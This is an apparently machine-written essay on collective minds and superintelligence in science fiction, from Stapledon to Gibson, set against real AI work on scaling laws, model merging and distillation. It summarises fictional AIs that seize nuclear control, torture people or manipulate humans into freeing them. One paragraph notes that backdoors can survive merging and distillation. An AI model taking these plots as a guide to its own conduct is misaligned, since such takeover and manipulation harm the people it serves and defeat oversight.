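# Science fiction, superintelligence and collective machine minds

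## Group minds and thinking machines: the words and the first stories

Writers of science fiction have long imagined minds larger than a human one. Some of these minds consist of many creatures that think together. Others are machines, usually computers or networks of computers in stories since the Second World War. AI researchers now discuss similar things as real possibilities, such as a program that outthinks every person, or a great many programs that work together as one system. This resemblance is weak evidence that the stories helped to produce the research ideas, because two people can arrive at the same idea independently. A citation, a borrowed name or a researcher's own recollection is better evidence, and "documented influence" here means influence supported by evidence of this kind.

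### The words

A *group mind* is several minds linked so closely that the whole thinks or acts as one, though its members may keep their own identities. A *hive mind* is a group mind whose members have little or no will or identity of their own. Usage is looser than these definitions. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, edited by Jesse Sheidlower and begun as an offshoot of the Oxford English Dictionary, treats the two terms as synonyms. In the SF Encyclopedia's *Hive Minds*, Brian Stableford and David Langford note that some writers use "hive mind" for almost any linkage in which the whole dominates the parts. The narrower sense is still worth keeping because much of the argument in the stories is over whether the members survive as persons.

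The earliest quotation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *group mind* comes from *Last and First Men* (1930), by the English novelist and philosopher Olaf Stapledon. The term is older outside science fiction, since the psychologist William McDougall published a book called *The Group Mind* in 1920. According to the dictionary's entry for *hive mind*, Edmond Hamilton used that term in 1942 as a simile, comparing some telepathic creatures to bees, and James H. Schmitz used it directly in 1950 for a class of alien intelligence. Schmitz had also written in 1949 of a racial *overmind*, a single non-material consciousness composed of many beings' consciousnesses. The dictionary's first quotation that applies "hive mind" to an artificial intelligence is from 1984, and describes Wintermute in William Gibson's *Neuromancer*.

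"Superintelligence" is much older. Brigitte Nerlich's *Superintelligence* (2024) traces it to 1822, when it referred to God. From 1839 it could mean spiritual or paranormal insight, and from about 1876 a very powerful intellect. The first newspaper use Nerlich found was in a 1977 article on Algis Budrys's science fiction novel *Michaelmas*, whose hero has a self-aware computer program as his ally. The news database she searched has little from before the 1970s, so that date is weak evidence of a first use. The sense now current in AI comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

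Bostrom also wrote of *collective superintelligence*, a superintelligence made of many lesser intellects working together. The term combines the language used for machines with the language used for swarms. *Collective intelligence* is a different concept. It is a group's ability to solve problems, measured for the group as a whole rather than for its members. A market or a research team can have a lot of collective intelligence without anyone supposing that it has a mind.

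### Insects, telepaths and the next species

The biological line of stories starts with insects. According to the SF Encyclopedia, H. G. Wells's *The First Men in the Moon* (1901) was the first of many novels to depict an alien hive society. The Selenites, Wells's Moon people, resemble ants. Their society breeds and shapes each of them for one job, and the giant-brained "Grand Lunar" is its head. They do not share thoughts. Wells contributed the idea of a whole society organised like one body, and the question of what that does to its members.

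Stapledon described a physical link between the minds. The Martians of *Last and First Men* are cloudlets of microscopic units that keep in touch by radiation. Stapledon compares the nerves of an earthly animal to telephone wires, and the Martian units to mobile "wireless stations". Each cloudlet is normally an individual, but in a public crisis it wakes to find itself the mind of the whole race, perceiving through every other cloudlet's senses.

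Stapledon then argues that this achievement is worth very little. The Martians are nearly identical in character, so joining them makes their common mind larger but no more able. That mind formed in an age of racial wars and remains military. New ideas begin with individuals and reach the common mind only after most individuals hold them.

The last human species in the same novel uses a similar mechanism more successfully. Its designers want a higher order of mind but know that a single brain cannot safely exceed a certain weight, so they spread the work over ninety-six people. The members differ sharply in temperament, and each has a special brain organ that is useless on its own. When linked, they understand things that none of them could grasp alone. They remain individuals who potter in the garden and laugh at each other's foibles, and a group can replace every member over time and still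 be the same mind. Stapledon thus suggests that a group mind can be more than its members only if they vary, a claim that could in principle be tested on real groups.

Stapledon described more group minds in *Star Maker* (1937). Flocks of birds no bigger than sparrows form single minds of human rank. The narrator first thinks the birds are linked by telepathy, then learns that they use radio, which works within about a cubic mile. A bird that strays outside this range becomes a simple instinctive animal. On other planets, swarms of insect-like creatures share a mind that persists as individual members die. This mind can no longer attend to its own farming and industry, much as people do not attend to their digestion. In the preface, Stapledon thanks the physicist J. D. Bernal for ideas about artificial planets.

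Theodore Sturgeon's *More Than Human* (1953) describes a group mind only the size of a household. Its members are a handful of outcasts, most of them children, who together form what Sturgeon calls *Homo Gestalt*. One moves objects by thought, twins teleport, an infant computes, and another member directs them all. They divide the work like organs in a body, but they keep their own names, tempers and grudges, and the group can lose its leader and gain another.

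Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End*, from the same year, takes the opposite view of the members. The children of the last human generation merge completely and join a cosmic Overmind, while their parents can only look on. Clarke had already used the idea in "Rescue Party" (1946), in which an alien scholar tries to prove that all intelligent races will eventually give up individual consciousness. Also in 1946, the Pittsburgh philosopher Oliver Reiser published *World Sensorium*, which treated radio and radar as the nerves of an emerging world brain. The historian Thomas Moynihan, in *Are We Accidentally Building A Planetary Brain?*, reports that Reiser and Clarke corresponded, but this does not establish who took what from whom.

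### Machines before the computer

Fiction about thinking machines is older than Wells's ants. Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) contains a mock treatise, "The Book of the Machines", which argues that machines evolve far faster than animals, might one day become conscious, and already have people to feed and tend them. It convinces the citizens of Butler's imaginary country to destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years. The mathematician Alan Turing later cited the book.

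E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) concerns dependence more than thought. People live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies air, food and conversation, and they slowly come to worship it. Forster gives no sign that the Machine has a mind. It keeps its hold on people because each attendant understands one part of it and nobody understands the whole. Gaston de Pawlowski's French novel of 1912, *Voyage au pays de la quatrième dimension*, goes further. By Moynihan's account, an unconscious planetary organism grows unnoticed out of global exchange and reduces people to its cells.

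In April 1930 a London theatre staged Lionel Britton's *Brain*, a play about a mechanical brain in the Sahara that grows until it does all the world's thinking, while people come to function as its neurons. Britton, a self-educated socialist with Stalinist sympathies, approved of this future. Bertrand Russell, who otherwise admired Britton, objected that a body is a poor model for a society because the brain rules it autocratically, and asked whether we have any reason to think that hair and nails enjoy being cut.

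Stapledon's novel of the same year, *Last and First Men*, has a half-living counterpart. In the chapter on the first of the "Great Brains", experimenters grow a brain twelve feet across, which goes mad and dies after four years, partly under its own weight. They later succeed by spreading brain cells through pigeon-holes in a concrete turret some forty feet wide, with an electric pump for a heart and a fan for lungs. The creature surpasses its teachers, gives advice that works, and eventually becomes an autocrat whose servants no longer understand the errands they run. The plan to build such a brain had earlier divided humanity into two parties and led to a few centuries of intermittent religious war. The last humans in the novel link ninety-six brains instead, so the book includes both building one bigger brain and connecting many as routes to a greater mind.

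Neither Britton nor Stapledon strictly separated biology from machinery. But *Brain* was forgotten along with its author, and so few people encountered its idea that it cannot have influenced many.

### What the computer changed

Before 1945, superhuman intelligence in fiction generally belonged to living things. In *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents in J.D. Beresford's Innovative Work*, the writer Ted Chiang discusses Victor Stott, the boy in J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911) whom critics generally consider the first fictional superintelligence. Chiang argues that readers first had to see evolution as a ladder that could continue past humanity. They also had to think of intelligence as a quantity, as psychologists from Francis Galton to Alfred Binet had taught them to. Beresford kills Victor before the boy can do much. Many later writers also killed their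 prodigies early, which spared them from describing what someone far cleverer than the author would do.

Artificial beings had living bodies too. Literariness's *Artificial Intelligence and Artificial Life* contrasts Mary Shelley's creature and Karel Čapek's robots, which are intelligent because they are alive, with the computer, which made it possible to be intelligent without being alive. At about the same time, cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, gave engineers and biologists a common language of signals and feedback. Journalists called the first computers "giant brains". In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the Machines that manage the world economy never appear, and the characters have to infer what the Machines are doing.

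Computers made group minds easier to write about. A writer who wanted to join several human minds had to invent telepathy, or radio organs as Stapledon did, but computers already exchanged signals, so a writer could connect them without explaining how. In Clarke's 1960s story "Dial F for Frankenstein", a mind awakens in the world's telephone exchanges, and in Gibson's fiction artificial intelligences merge.

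Science fiction was slower to replace the living genius. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described an *ultraintelligent machine* that would far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Such a machine could design better machines, which would design better ones still, a runaway process Good called an *intelligence explosion*. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that progress in computing would lead to a machine superintelligence, and he popularised *singularity* as the term for the point beyond which the future becomes unpredictable. Chiang holds that the singularity has since largely replaced the biological superhuman in science fiction. He knows the field well, but he supports this with examples rather than counts.

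The phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in a story before it named the research field. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *artificial intelligence* records a 1951 use by Edmond Hamilton, also the source of the earlier bee example. In *Antedating of "Artificial Intelligence"*, Fred Shapiro (2022) recalled giving the Oxford English Dictionary its 1955 citation, then searching for an older one until it seemed hopeless. John McCarthy and colleagues used the phrase in 1955 in their proposal for the workshop that launched the field, but the Hamilton citation gives no evidence that he influenced them.

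### The end of the individual, or the goal of evolution

Science fiction writers have never agreed on whether a group mind is a good thing. The SF Encyclopedia finds that most novels about hivelike human societies treat them as repugnant, often as "the ultimate totalitarian Dystopia". Its examples include David H. Keller's *The Human Termites* (1929), *The Riddle of the Tower* (1944) by Beresford and Esmé Wynne-Tyson, and Edward Hyams's *Morrow's Ants* (1975). Stapledon, Sturgeon and Clarke are the chief authors in another tradition, in which evolution is leading towards some kind of group mind.

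The politics of the 1930s account for part of the fear. Paul Gurk wrote *Tuzub-37* in Nazi Berlin as a protest against Hitler, and in it humanity has fused into one uniform mass. Britton visited the Soviet Union in 1935 and came home disillusioned. Stapledon compared the Martian public mind to a conscious version of Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's name for the state as an artificial person. He also opened *Star Maker* with a warning about fascism. Yet *Star Maker* includes a war in which the party of the world-mind overwhelms its opponents by radio, breaking up their minds or absorbing them. The narrator reports the outcome with more astonishment than disapproval.

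But totalitarianism cannot be the whole explanation, because Wells and Keller wrote before Hitler took power. Insect colonies had already given people a reason to fear group minds. The American entomologist William Morton Wheeler, who popularised the word "superorganism" for an ant colony, observed that worker ants had given up wings, fertility and much of their brains to belong to it. Moynihan reports that Wheeler shuddered at the thought of humanity going the same way.

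Whether writers present a group mind as good or bad seems to depend on what happens to its members. Stapledon's last humans and Sturgeon's outcasts stay recognisable as people, and readers can want what they have. The children in Clarke's *Childhood's End* do not, which makes the novel hard to classify, since it reads as an advance for the species and a catastrophe for everyone in it. Hives that absorb outsiders frighten writers most. The best known are the Borg of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, who are part flesh and part machine and tell their victims that they "will be assimilated".

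The hostility softened somewhat after the 1960s. Robert A. Heinlein's *Starship Troopers* (1959) assumed that human individualists and alien hives must fight to the death, but Joe Haldeman's *The Forever War* (1974) suggested that humanity might gain from making peace. Orson Scott Card followed *Ender's Game* (1985), in which humans nearly exterminate a hive species, with a sequel about guilt. Card's aliens also show how much the fiction has come to differ from real insect biology. Their queens do all the thinking and control the workers, whereas a real ant queen lays eggs and does not direct the other ants.

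These stories combine minds in five main ways, and the differences matter for any comparison with real computers.

| How the minds combine | What becomes of the parts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A network wakes | The parts had no minds before; one mind appears | Clarke, "Dial F for Frankenstein" |
| Machines merge | No separate decision-maker remains | Gibson, *Neuromancer* |
| A machine absorbs people | Human minds enter it, willingly or by force | The Borg, *Star Trek: The Next Generation* |
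| One mind runs many bodies | The bodies have no will of their own | Card, *Ender's Game* |
| A group thinks as one | Members may keep their identities | Sturgeon, *More Than Human* |

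## Computers that wake up or fuse with each other

Group-mind stories in which a network wakes up or two computers become one are the easiest to compare with real engineering, because people have since built networks far larger than the fictional ones and worked out how to merge some of them.

### Enough switches make a mind

In Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954), which is about a page long, engineers have wired together all the computing machines of ninety-six billion planets. Dwar Ev, one of the engineers, throws the switch that completes the circuit. A colleague asks the machine whether there is a God, a question no single machine had been able to answer. "Yes, now there is a God," the machine replies. Dwar Ev leaps for the switch, but a bolt of lightning from a clear sky strikes him down and fuses the switch shut.

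Brown's engineers want to combine the knowledge of all the galaxies, and the resulting machine could plausibly answer questions that no single machine could. But combining knowledge does not explain why the machine wants to stay switched on or how it produces lightning. Brown did not need to explain either, because the story is a dark joke.

In Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein", reprinted in his collection *The Wind from the Sun* (1972), new satellites join the world's telephone exchanges into a single system at midnight. Shortly before two in the morning on 1 December 1975, every telephone in the world rings. Over lunch in London, some communications engineers try to explain the calls. A mathematician named John Williams argues that the brain is a system of switches joined by nerves, and a telephone exchange is a system of switches joined by wires. A colleague objects that the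 brain has some fifteen billion neurons, far more than an exchange has switches. Williams answers that the world's exchanges together passed that figure around 1960 and now have about five times that many switches, but that they worked more or less independently until the night before.

Williams then compares the exchanges to two lumps of uranium-235, which do nothing while apart but make a hole half a mile wide, rather than a larger lump, when pushed together. Asked what "critical" could mean for telephones, he suggests consciousness. *Re: Singularity*, a mailing-list post by Gregory Sullivan (1997) that quotes the English text, gives the fuller phrase "a weird sort of consciousness".

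The engineers go on to discuss how this mind could use broadcasting stations, radar and electronic libraries as its senses, and remote-controlled equipment as its limbs. Williams expects it to act like a newborn and look for food, which for it is electricity, and the café lights have been flickering since the engineers sat down. He expects it to play next. Traffic stops, banks close, the newspaper prints gibberish, and American bases launch missiles. One engineer points out that they only need to switch off the satellites. A few minutes later, the BBC reports that the satellites have stopped obeying commands from the ground.

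Williams objects that calling the telephone system a giant brain is crudely anthropomorphic. He then treats it as a baby, which is at least as anthropomorphic, and the second half of the plot depends on this comparison. Human babies seek food because evolution gave them hunger, but Clarke gives no reason why a telephone network should have any drives.

Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, later recalled Clarke's story as an inspiration, but reference works disagree about when it appeared. History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"* gives 1961. The SF Encyclopedia's *Internet* entry dates its publication in *Playboy* to January 1965 in one paragraph and January 1964 in another. Clarke's collection dates the story to June 1963, which rules out 1961 and fits January 1964 best.

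Robert A. Heinlein used a similar threshold in *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), but with one growing machine instead of a network. The authorities on the Moon install a computer to work out the paths of cargo launches, then keep attaching memory banks and other equipment so it can run more of the colony. By its third year it has one and a half times as many "neuristors" as a human brain has neurons, and it wakes up. The narrator, a repairman who names it Mike, reports that psychologists expect any brain with enough associational paths to become self-aware, and he sees no reason the paths must be protein. Mike spends much of his early life on practical jokes. After a bombardment near the end of the novel, he still works as a computer but no longer speaks as a person, and the repairman never finds out why.

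The SF Encyclopedia says that routine stories of this type rest on "a vague sense that sufficient connectivity could spontaneously generate inimical AIs", and gives Brown's "Answer" and Clarke's "Dial F" as early examples. "Vague" is a fair description of Brown's story but a little harsh for Clarke's, which gives a quantity, a threshold and a physical analogy, so readers can see where the idea goes wrong.

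### What a telephone exchange lacks

The analogy with uranium fails first. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons, each of which may split another nucleus. In a small lump, most of the neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. In a larger lump, more of them hit other nuclei before they can escape. The lump is critical when each split causes, on average, one more. Physicists can therefore explain step by step why changing the lump's size changes its behaviour.

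Telephone switches have no such multiplication. A switch closes because a caller dials a number, and it sets off only the other switches needed for that call. Connecting two exchanges lets more people reach each other, but if nobody dials, the combined system is as idle as the separate exchanges would be.

The comparison with the brain has a different weakness. The connections between neurons change in strength as an animal learns, and artificial neural networks copy this property in simplified form. Such a network consists of simple units, and each connection between units has a number, its *weight*, that determines how strongly one affects the other. Training needs an objective, which is some measure of how wrong the network's answers are, such as how badly it predicts the next word of a text. It also needs a learning rule. The usual one works out how the error would change if each weight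 rose slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

After many repetitions, a neural network's weights store what it has learned. A telephone exchange of the 1960s has nothing comparable. Its switches open again when the caller hangs up, so the call leaves no lasting change. The exchange doesn't measure error, and it couldn't use such a measure to improve its connections. Five times as many switches would let it handle more calls but wouldn't enable it to learn.

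Natural selection removed badly wired animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas Clarke's network has less than two hours between its connection and its first cry. This difference weakens a possible defence of Clarke, that nobody gave the brain an objective either. Heinlein's version is more plausible on this point, because Mike has circuits for association and was built to answer questions from incomplete data, so he has something to learn with. Heinlein still attributes the final step, from a capable machine to a self-aware one, to the number of parts.

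Engineers have since passed these numbers without noticing anything wake. Clarke's exchanges would have had about seventy-five billion switches. One Nvidia H100, a chip for training AI that went on sale in 2022, has eighty billion transistors, and it does nothing until somebody loads a program. (Neuroscientists now put the human brain at roughly eighty-six billion neurons, so by the modern count Clarke's network would have fallen slightly short.)

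The internet connects billions of devices, each with a great many transistors. Its routers, the machines that direct traffic, adjust only by updating their lists of which way to send data. They do not change how they handle a message based on whether the last one was true or useful. The computers at either end run whatever programs their owners chose. There is no agreed test for consciousness, so nobody can prove that the internet lacks it. But Clarke's network reveals its consciousness by seizing satellites and launching missiles, and the internet has done nothing like that on its own.

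Later writers applied the idea to computer networks instead of telephone exchanges. In *Manacle-Forged Minds*, a scholarly article on computers in fiction, John B. Ower (1974) asked what would happen if the many "private" computers joined into one vast public network. In 1993 Vinge included a network that "wakes up" among the ways superhuman intelligence might arrive.

### What size does contribute

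Clarke and Heinlein were right that a network's size matters, provided someone trains it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models with between fewer than a thousand and about 1.5 billion weights. When neither data nor training time was the limit, the error in predicting text was proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of weights. Doubling the network cut the error by about 5 per cent. The improvement was steady over the whole range, with no sign of a critical mass.

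Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that having more connections does not by itself make a model more capable. An untrained network of any size produces noise. Hoffmann's team trained a model of 70 billion weights, called Chinchilla, on more than four times as much text as an earlier model of 280 billion weights, with about the same amount of computing. The smaller model did better on most tests.

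Researchers have disagreed about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they get larger. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities, such as arithmetic with several digits, were absent in smaller models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. Suppose a model must get ten digits right to earn any credit, and its accuracy on each digit improves from 80 to 95 per cent. Its chance of a perfect answer then jumps from about 11 to 60 per cent, although nothing abrupt has happened inside it. Neither group measured consciousness, which Clarke's engineers and Heinlein's repairman treat as coming with greater ability.

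### Two machines become one

In three well-known stories from after 1965, machines merge until they no longer make decisions separately. The stories differ in what the machines pass to each other.

In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), the United States of North America gives control of its nuclear weapons to a sealed computer that nobody can switch off. Colossus announces that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, Guardian, and asks to be connected to it. The two machines start with elementary arithmetic, advance to mathematics that their designers cannot follow, and develop their own language. When the alarmed leaders cut the connection, the machines launch missiles and refuse to relent until the leaders restore it. From then on, the two machines act as one and give orders under the name Colossus.

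Colossus and the rival government's computer exchange only messages, so in principle each could have remained a separate machine. Each government built its computer to deter the other side, but once the machines share everything, they no longer oppose each other. The two governments can no longer make the final decision on anything important, and neither can Charles Forbin, who designed Colossus and had been confident in it.

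Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) has a less orderly merger. By Ower's account, American, Russian and Chinese computer complexes reach a certain sophistication during a third world war, become conscious, merge and destroy humanity. Ellison's wording suggests a slightly different order, in which a single mind, AM, wakes first and then links in the rest, without any negotiation between three minds. LitCharts' *Humanity vs Technology* quotes a character's explanation that the builders kept adding elements until they had honeycombed the planet, when "one day AM woke up and knew who he was, and he linked himself".

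AM takes data from the three complexes, largely about killing, but Ellison shows nothing American, Russian or Chinese in him. AM has even killed off unproductive parts of his own bulk. He makes decisions alone, and he chooses to keep five people alive and torture them. Ower sees AM as a parody of a loving God. AM can hurt his prisoners almost without limit, but he cannot bring them back to life once they have killed each other.

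In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), one family company owns two artificial intelligences. Wintermute plans and acts, but it has no settled personality and takes on other people's appearances to speak. Neuromancer has a personality and can store those of others. One of the company's founders gave Wintermute a compulsion to unite with Neuromancer, but the law forbids an AI to grow in this way and a hardware lock prevents it. Wintermute manipulates a group of criminals into breaking the company's defences with a military virus and obtaining the password, which must be spoken aloud at a terminal.

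Neither machine survives the merger as itself. The new being tells Case, the hacker who helped to free it, that it is no longer Wintermute and is now the matrix, the world's data network. It makes its own decisions but does not govern anyone. It has found another of its kind in a distant star system and is talking to it, while Case goes back to work. This is the only one of the three mergers that adds an ability one partner lacked, because Colossus and Guardian are near duplicates and AM combines three armies' computers of the same kind.

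### Messages, shared memory and votes

Ordinary programs routinely exchange messages without merging. Each runs its own code, keeps its own memory and determines its own next step. Programs can also share memory, so that whatever one writes is immediately available to the others. They can then overwrite each other's work, so programmers add rules about who may write and when. Under both arrangements, the programs still make their decisions separately, however fast the connection. Teams of AI agents also work in these ways.

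Messages can nevertheless make several computers act as one, so this part of Jones's plot is less far-fetched than it looks. Banks and cloud companies keep copies of important records on several machines. Each machine runs the same program from the same starting state, and the machines vote on the order in which to process new instructions. They therefore all arrive at the same result, and a customer sees one system. If a broken cable splits the machines into groups, only a group with a majority may continue. With two machines, neither has a majority, so both wait, unlike Colossus and Guardian when their line is broken.

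Engineers can combine trained networks more closely. *From Parameters to Behaviors* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 150 papers, classifies methods by whether the original models must keep running. They must in an *ensemble*, which asks several models the same question and combines their answers, and with a *router*, which picks one model for each question. In *model fusion*, engineers construct one new model that works without the originals. Gibson's machines are closest to model fusion. The simplest fusion method is to average the weights of two networks, but the resulting network can fail completely even when both originals are perfect.

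### Averaging two networks that do the same thing

In this example, a network has one input (x), two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies x by its input weight and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network then multiplies each result by an output weight and adds the two products to get the output.

Network A has input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1), so it computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). If x is 3, the result is 3 − 0 = 3, and if x is −3, the result is 0 − 3 = −3. Network A therefore returns whatever number it receives. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order and computes the same function.

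| Network | Input weights | Output weights | Output when x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 3 |
| B | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 3 |
| Average of A and B | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Average after reordering B | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 3 |

The plain average pairs A's first unit with B's first unit, which does the opposite job, so every weight cancels. Mixing in a smaller share of B also reduces the output. If a share λ of the mixture comes from B, each weight in A is multiplied by (1 − 2λ), and since the signal passes through two layers of weights, the output is (1 − 2λ)²x. The network returns only x/4 when B's share is one quarter and zero when it is one half, and the output returns to x as the mixture approaches pure B. Researchers call such a rise in error between two good networks a *loss barrier*.

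Swapping B's units before averaging fixes this. Each unit moves with its input and output weights, so B computes what it did before, but its first unit now matches A's first unit. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) applied the same idea to networks of realistic size. Two networks trained from different random starting points will almost never have their units in the same order, because a layer of n units has n! possible orders. ResNet50, a widely used image-recognition network, has about 10^55109 equivalent arrangements in total, compared with perhaps 10^82 atoms in the observable universe.

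Nobody can try all the orders, so Ainsworth and colleagues looked for matching units. One of their methods runs the same examples through both networks and pairs the units that respond alike. Another, which needs no data, multiplies each weight in A by the weight in the same position in B, adds up the products and looks for the order of units that makes the sum largest. For the small networks above, the sum is −4 before the swap and +4 after it. Deep networks are harder because reordering one layer also rearranges the inputs of the next, and finding the best order for all layers at once is intractable. The method therefore improves one layer at a time until no further change helps, which usually takes seconds or a few minutes.

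Ainsworth and colleagues removed the barrier entirely between networks that recognise handwritten digits, and between sufficiently wide networks that classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, they reduced it by 67 per cent. Barriers remained between narrow networks and between networks early in training. Either the method missed the right order in these cases, or such networks differ in ways that no reordering can fix.

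They also tried to combine different knowledge by merging two networks trained on separate halves of a collection with a hundred categories. One half was weighted heavily towards the first fifty categories and the other towards the last fifty. The merged network had a lower loss (a measure of error) on the whole collection than either parent, but not a higher share of correct answers. It did worse than both an ensemble of the two and a single network trained on everything. Merging lost some of the parents' knowledge in this experiment, whereas Brown's engineers expected the connected machine to know everything that its parts knew.

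### Why relatives merge well

Most successful mergers today start from models with a common ancestor. A company trains one large general model, and others *fine-tune* copies of it, training each further on a narrower task. According to Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, the original training gives each hidden unit a role, and fine-tuning changes the weights too little to shuffle those roles. The units of two fine-tuned copies are therefore still in matching order and don't need to be aligned.

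The toy network shows the difference. Suppose one descendant of A has a first input weight of 1.1 instead of 1, and another has a second output weight of size 0.9 instead of 1. The first returns 1.1x for positive numbers and x for negative ones. The second returns x for positive numbers and 0.9x for negative ones. Their average returns 1.05x for positive numbers and 0.95x for negative ones, halfway between the parents in both cases.

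Song and Zheng also bound how much averaging two models' weights can increase the loss. If two fully trained models have weights a distance d apart, the averaged model's loss exceeds the mean of their losses by at most (C/8)d², where C limits how sharply the loss can curve. Halving the distance cuts this maximum increase to a quarter. The bound requires a smooth loss, which real networks have only approximately, but it explains why closely related models are safer to merge.

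In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues used this property to make what they called *model soups*. They fine-tuned one model many times with different settings and averaged the resulting models instead of keeping only the best one. The averaged model reached the highest accuracy then known on ImageNet and took no more computing power to run than a single model.

Averaging also works, up to a point, on models with different skills. Researchers subtract the ancestor's weights from each descendant's to get a list of changes, called a *task vector*, and add several of these lists to the ancestor. If one list raises a weight and another lowers it, the changes cancel, as they did in the average of A and B. A method called TIES-Merging picks one direction for each weight and drops the changes in the other direction.

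### Model merging in 2025 and 2026

Merging many unrelated networks is harder than merging two. Ainsworth and colleagues had proposed aligning each network with the average of all the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may be a bad network before alignment, just as the average of A and B was. The paper instead merges networks in pairs, so that eight become four, then two, then one, and every step aligns one working network with another. This takes more computing than the original method.

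Merging networks of different designs is harder still, because their units may have no counterparts. Cai and colleagues recommend *distillation* for such cases, in which one model learns to reproduce the outputs of others. This doesn't require matching units or seeing inside the source models. Colossus and Guardian, which rival states built in secret from each other, would have this problem. Nobody could average them, but one could learn from the other's outputs.

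AI companies now combine models in this way on purpose. For DeepSeek-V4, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained separate experts in different domains, then combined them into one model through *on-policy* distillation. The new model writes its own text, and at each step the experts supply their probabilities for the next word or part of a word. The training therefore corrects mistakes that the new model actually makes. In outline, this resembles Gibson's plot, in which two specialised intelligences become a more complete one, though nothing suggests that DeepSeek had the novel in mind.

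Distillation can take a lot of processor time without producing a better model. Cai and colleagues cite a comparison across five domains in which two ways of combining weights scored 61.00 and 60.99, while distillation scored 60.46 after 967.9 hours of processor time. The ranking of methods changes from one experiment to another. Some combinations of skills fail completely, and no general theory predicts which ones, so engineers usually have to build and test a merged model to learn whether it works. Even then, an average score can hide the loss of an ability that one of the parent models had.

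The stories leave out this uncertainty. Jones, Ellison and Gibson all assume that the machines will be compatible and that the merged machine will be at least as capable as its parts. They also make merging irreversible, whereas engineers merge copies of models and can delete a poor result and return to the originals. Engineers also choose which models to merge and how, and the models are not known to want to unite.

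In Ellison's version, AM inherits the purpose of the war machines that went into him, and people do worry about a counterpart to this in real models. Cai and colleagues report that unsafe behaviour in one source model can survive a merger, and that an attacker can use a tampered model to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, in the merged one. Backdoors can also pass through distillation, and they remain after the model that introduced them is gone.

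## Machines that absorb human minds

In stories of *absorption*, a machine or collective takes a human mind into itself, with or without the person's consent. Computers that merge already store their information in a form that a computer can read, but absorbing a human mind requires getting it out of a brain first. Writers have disagreed about how the machine or collective does this, whether the person survives, and why it would want a human mind.

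### What the machine takes

The gentlest version is Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956). Over trillions of years, people ask a series of ever larger computers whether anything can stop the universe from running down, and each computer replies that it has too little data. By the end, humanity shares one mind spread over countless bodies. As the stars fade, these people fuse one at a time with the AC, a computer that exists outside ordinary space, and each loses their identity in a way that is "somehow not a loss but a gain". Asimov doesn't explain how this happens or what the AC gains from it. The AC has been collecting data all along, and it works out the answer alone after the last person has joined.

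In Rudy Rucker's *Software* (1982), Cobb Anderson is an old man with a failing heart who once gave robots free will. Their descendants on the Moon offer him immortality. They destroy his brain by taking it apart to record its pattern. The recording then controls a robot body and regards itself as Cobb. The biggest robots want to merge all robot minds into their own processors, and they treat a recorded person as another program to run.

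In Greg Bear's "Blood Music" (1983), the biotechnologist Vergil Ulam turns his own white blood cells into tiny computers and injects himself with them to smuggle them out of a laboratory. They become intelligent, rebuild his body and spread. The story ends as the narrator and his wife grow together in their flat, and leaves open how much of them will survive. Bear's 1985 novel of the same name is more hopeful. The cells dissolve most of the people in North America but preserve their minds, and the novel follows one man whose thoughts continue inside the colony after his body is gone. The cells gain human memories and learn from them about a world too large for a cell to perceive.

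In Michael Swanwick's *Vacuum Flowers* (1987), the Comprise has absorbed nearly everyone on Earth through implants that connect their brains. Its members keep their bodies but hardly any will of their own. The Comprise has billions of brains, but its parts lose coordination when they travel far from Earth because signals take too long to arrive. It therefore pursues the heroine, whose personality is unusually resistant to change. Vinge cited this novel and *Blood Music* in 1993.

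The Borg of *Star Trek* are mainly interested in technology when they first appear, in 1989. A year later they capture Captain Picard, fit him with implants and use what he knows to destroy a fleet. His crew rescue him and he remembers everything, so absorption by the Borg suppresses a person without erasing him.

In Dan Simmons's *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990), the sequel to *Hyperion*, people learn that artificial intelligences have been using their brains for processing power whenever they step through the portals between worlds. The victims keep their memories and notice nothing. The machines use the extra processing power to build a godlike intelligence.

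In *Hive and Distributed Mind*, Matthews (2023) separates stories of possession from stories of willing union. Whether the characters consent seems to affect the tone more than whether their identities survive. Asimov's people willingly give up their identities for good and the mood is serene, while Picard's capture is nightmarish even though he recovers his.

### What brain-to-brain links have carried

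Real links between brains carry far less information than most of these stories require. *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* (Rao, Stocco and colleagues, 2014) describes the first such link between people, demonstrated in 2013. One person imagined moving a hand while watching a computer game. Electrodes on the scalp picked up the change in brain activity, and a computer sent the signal over the internet to a magnetic coil, which made a second person's hand move.

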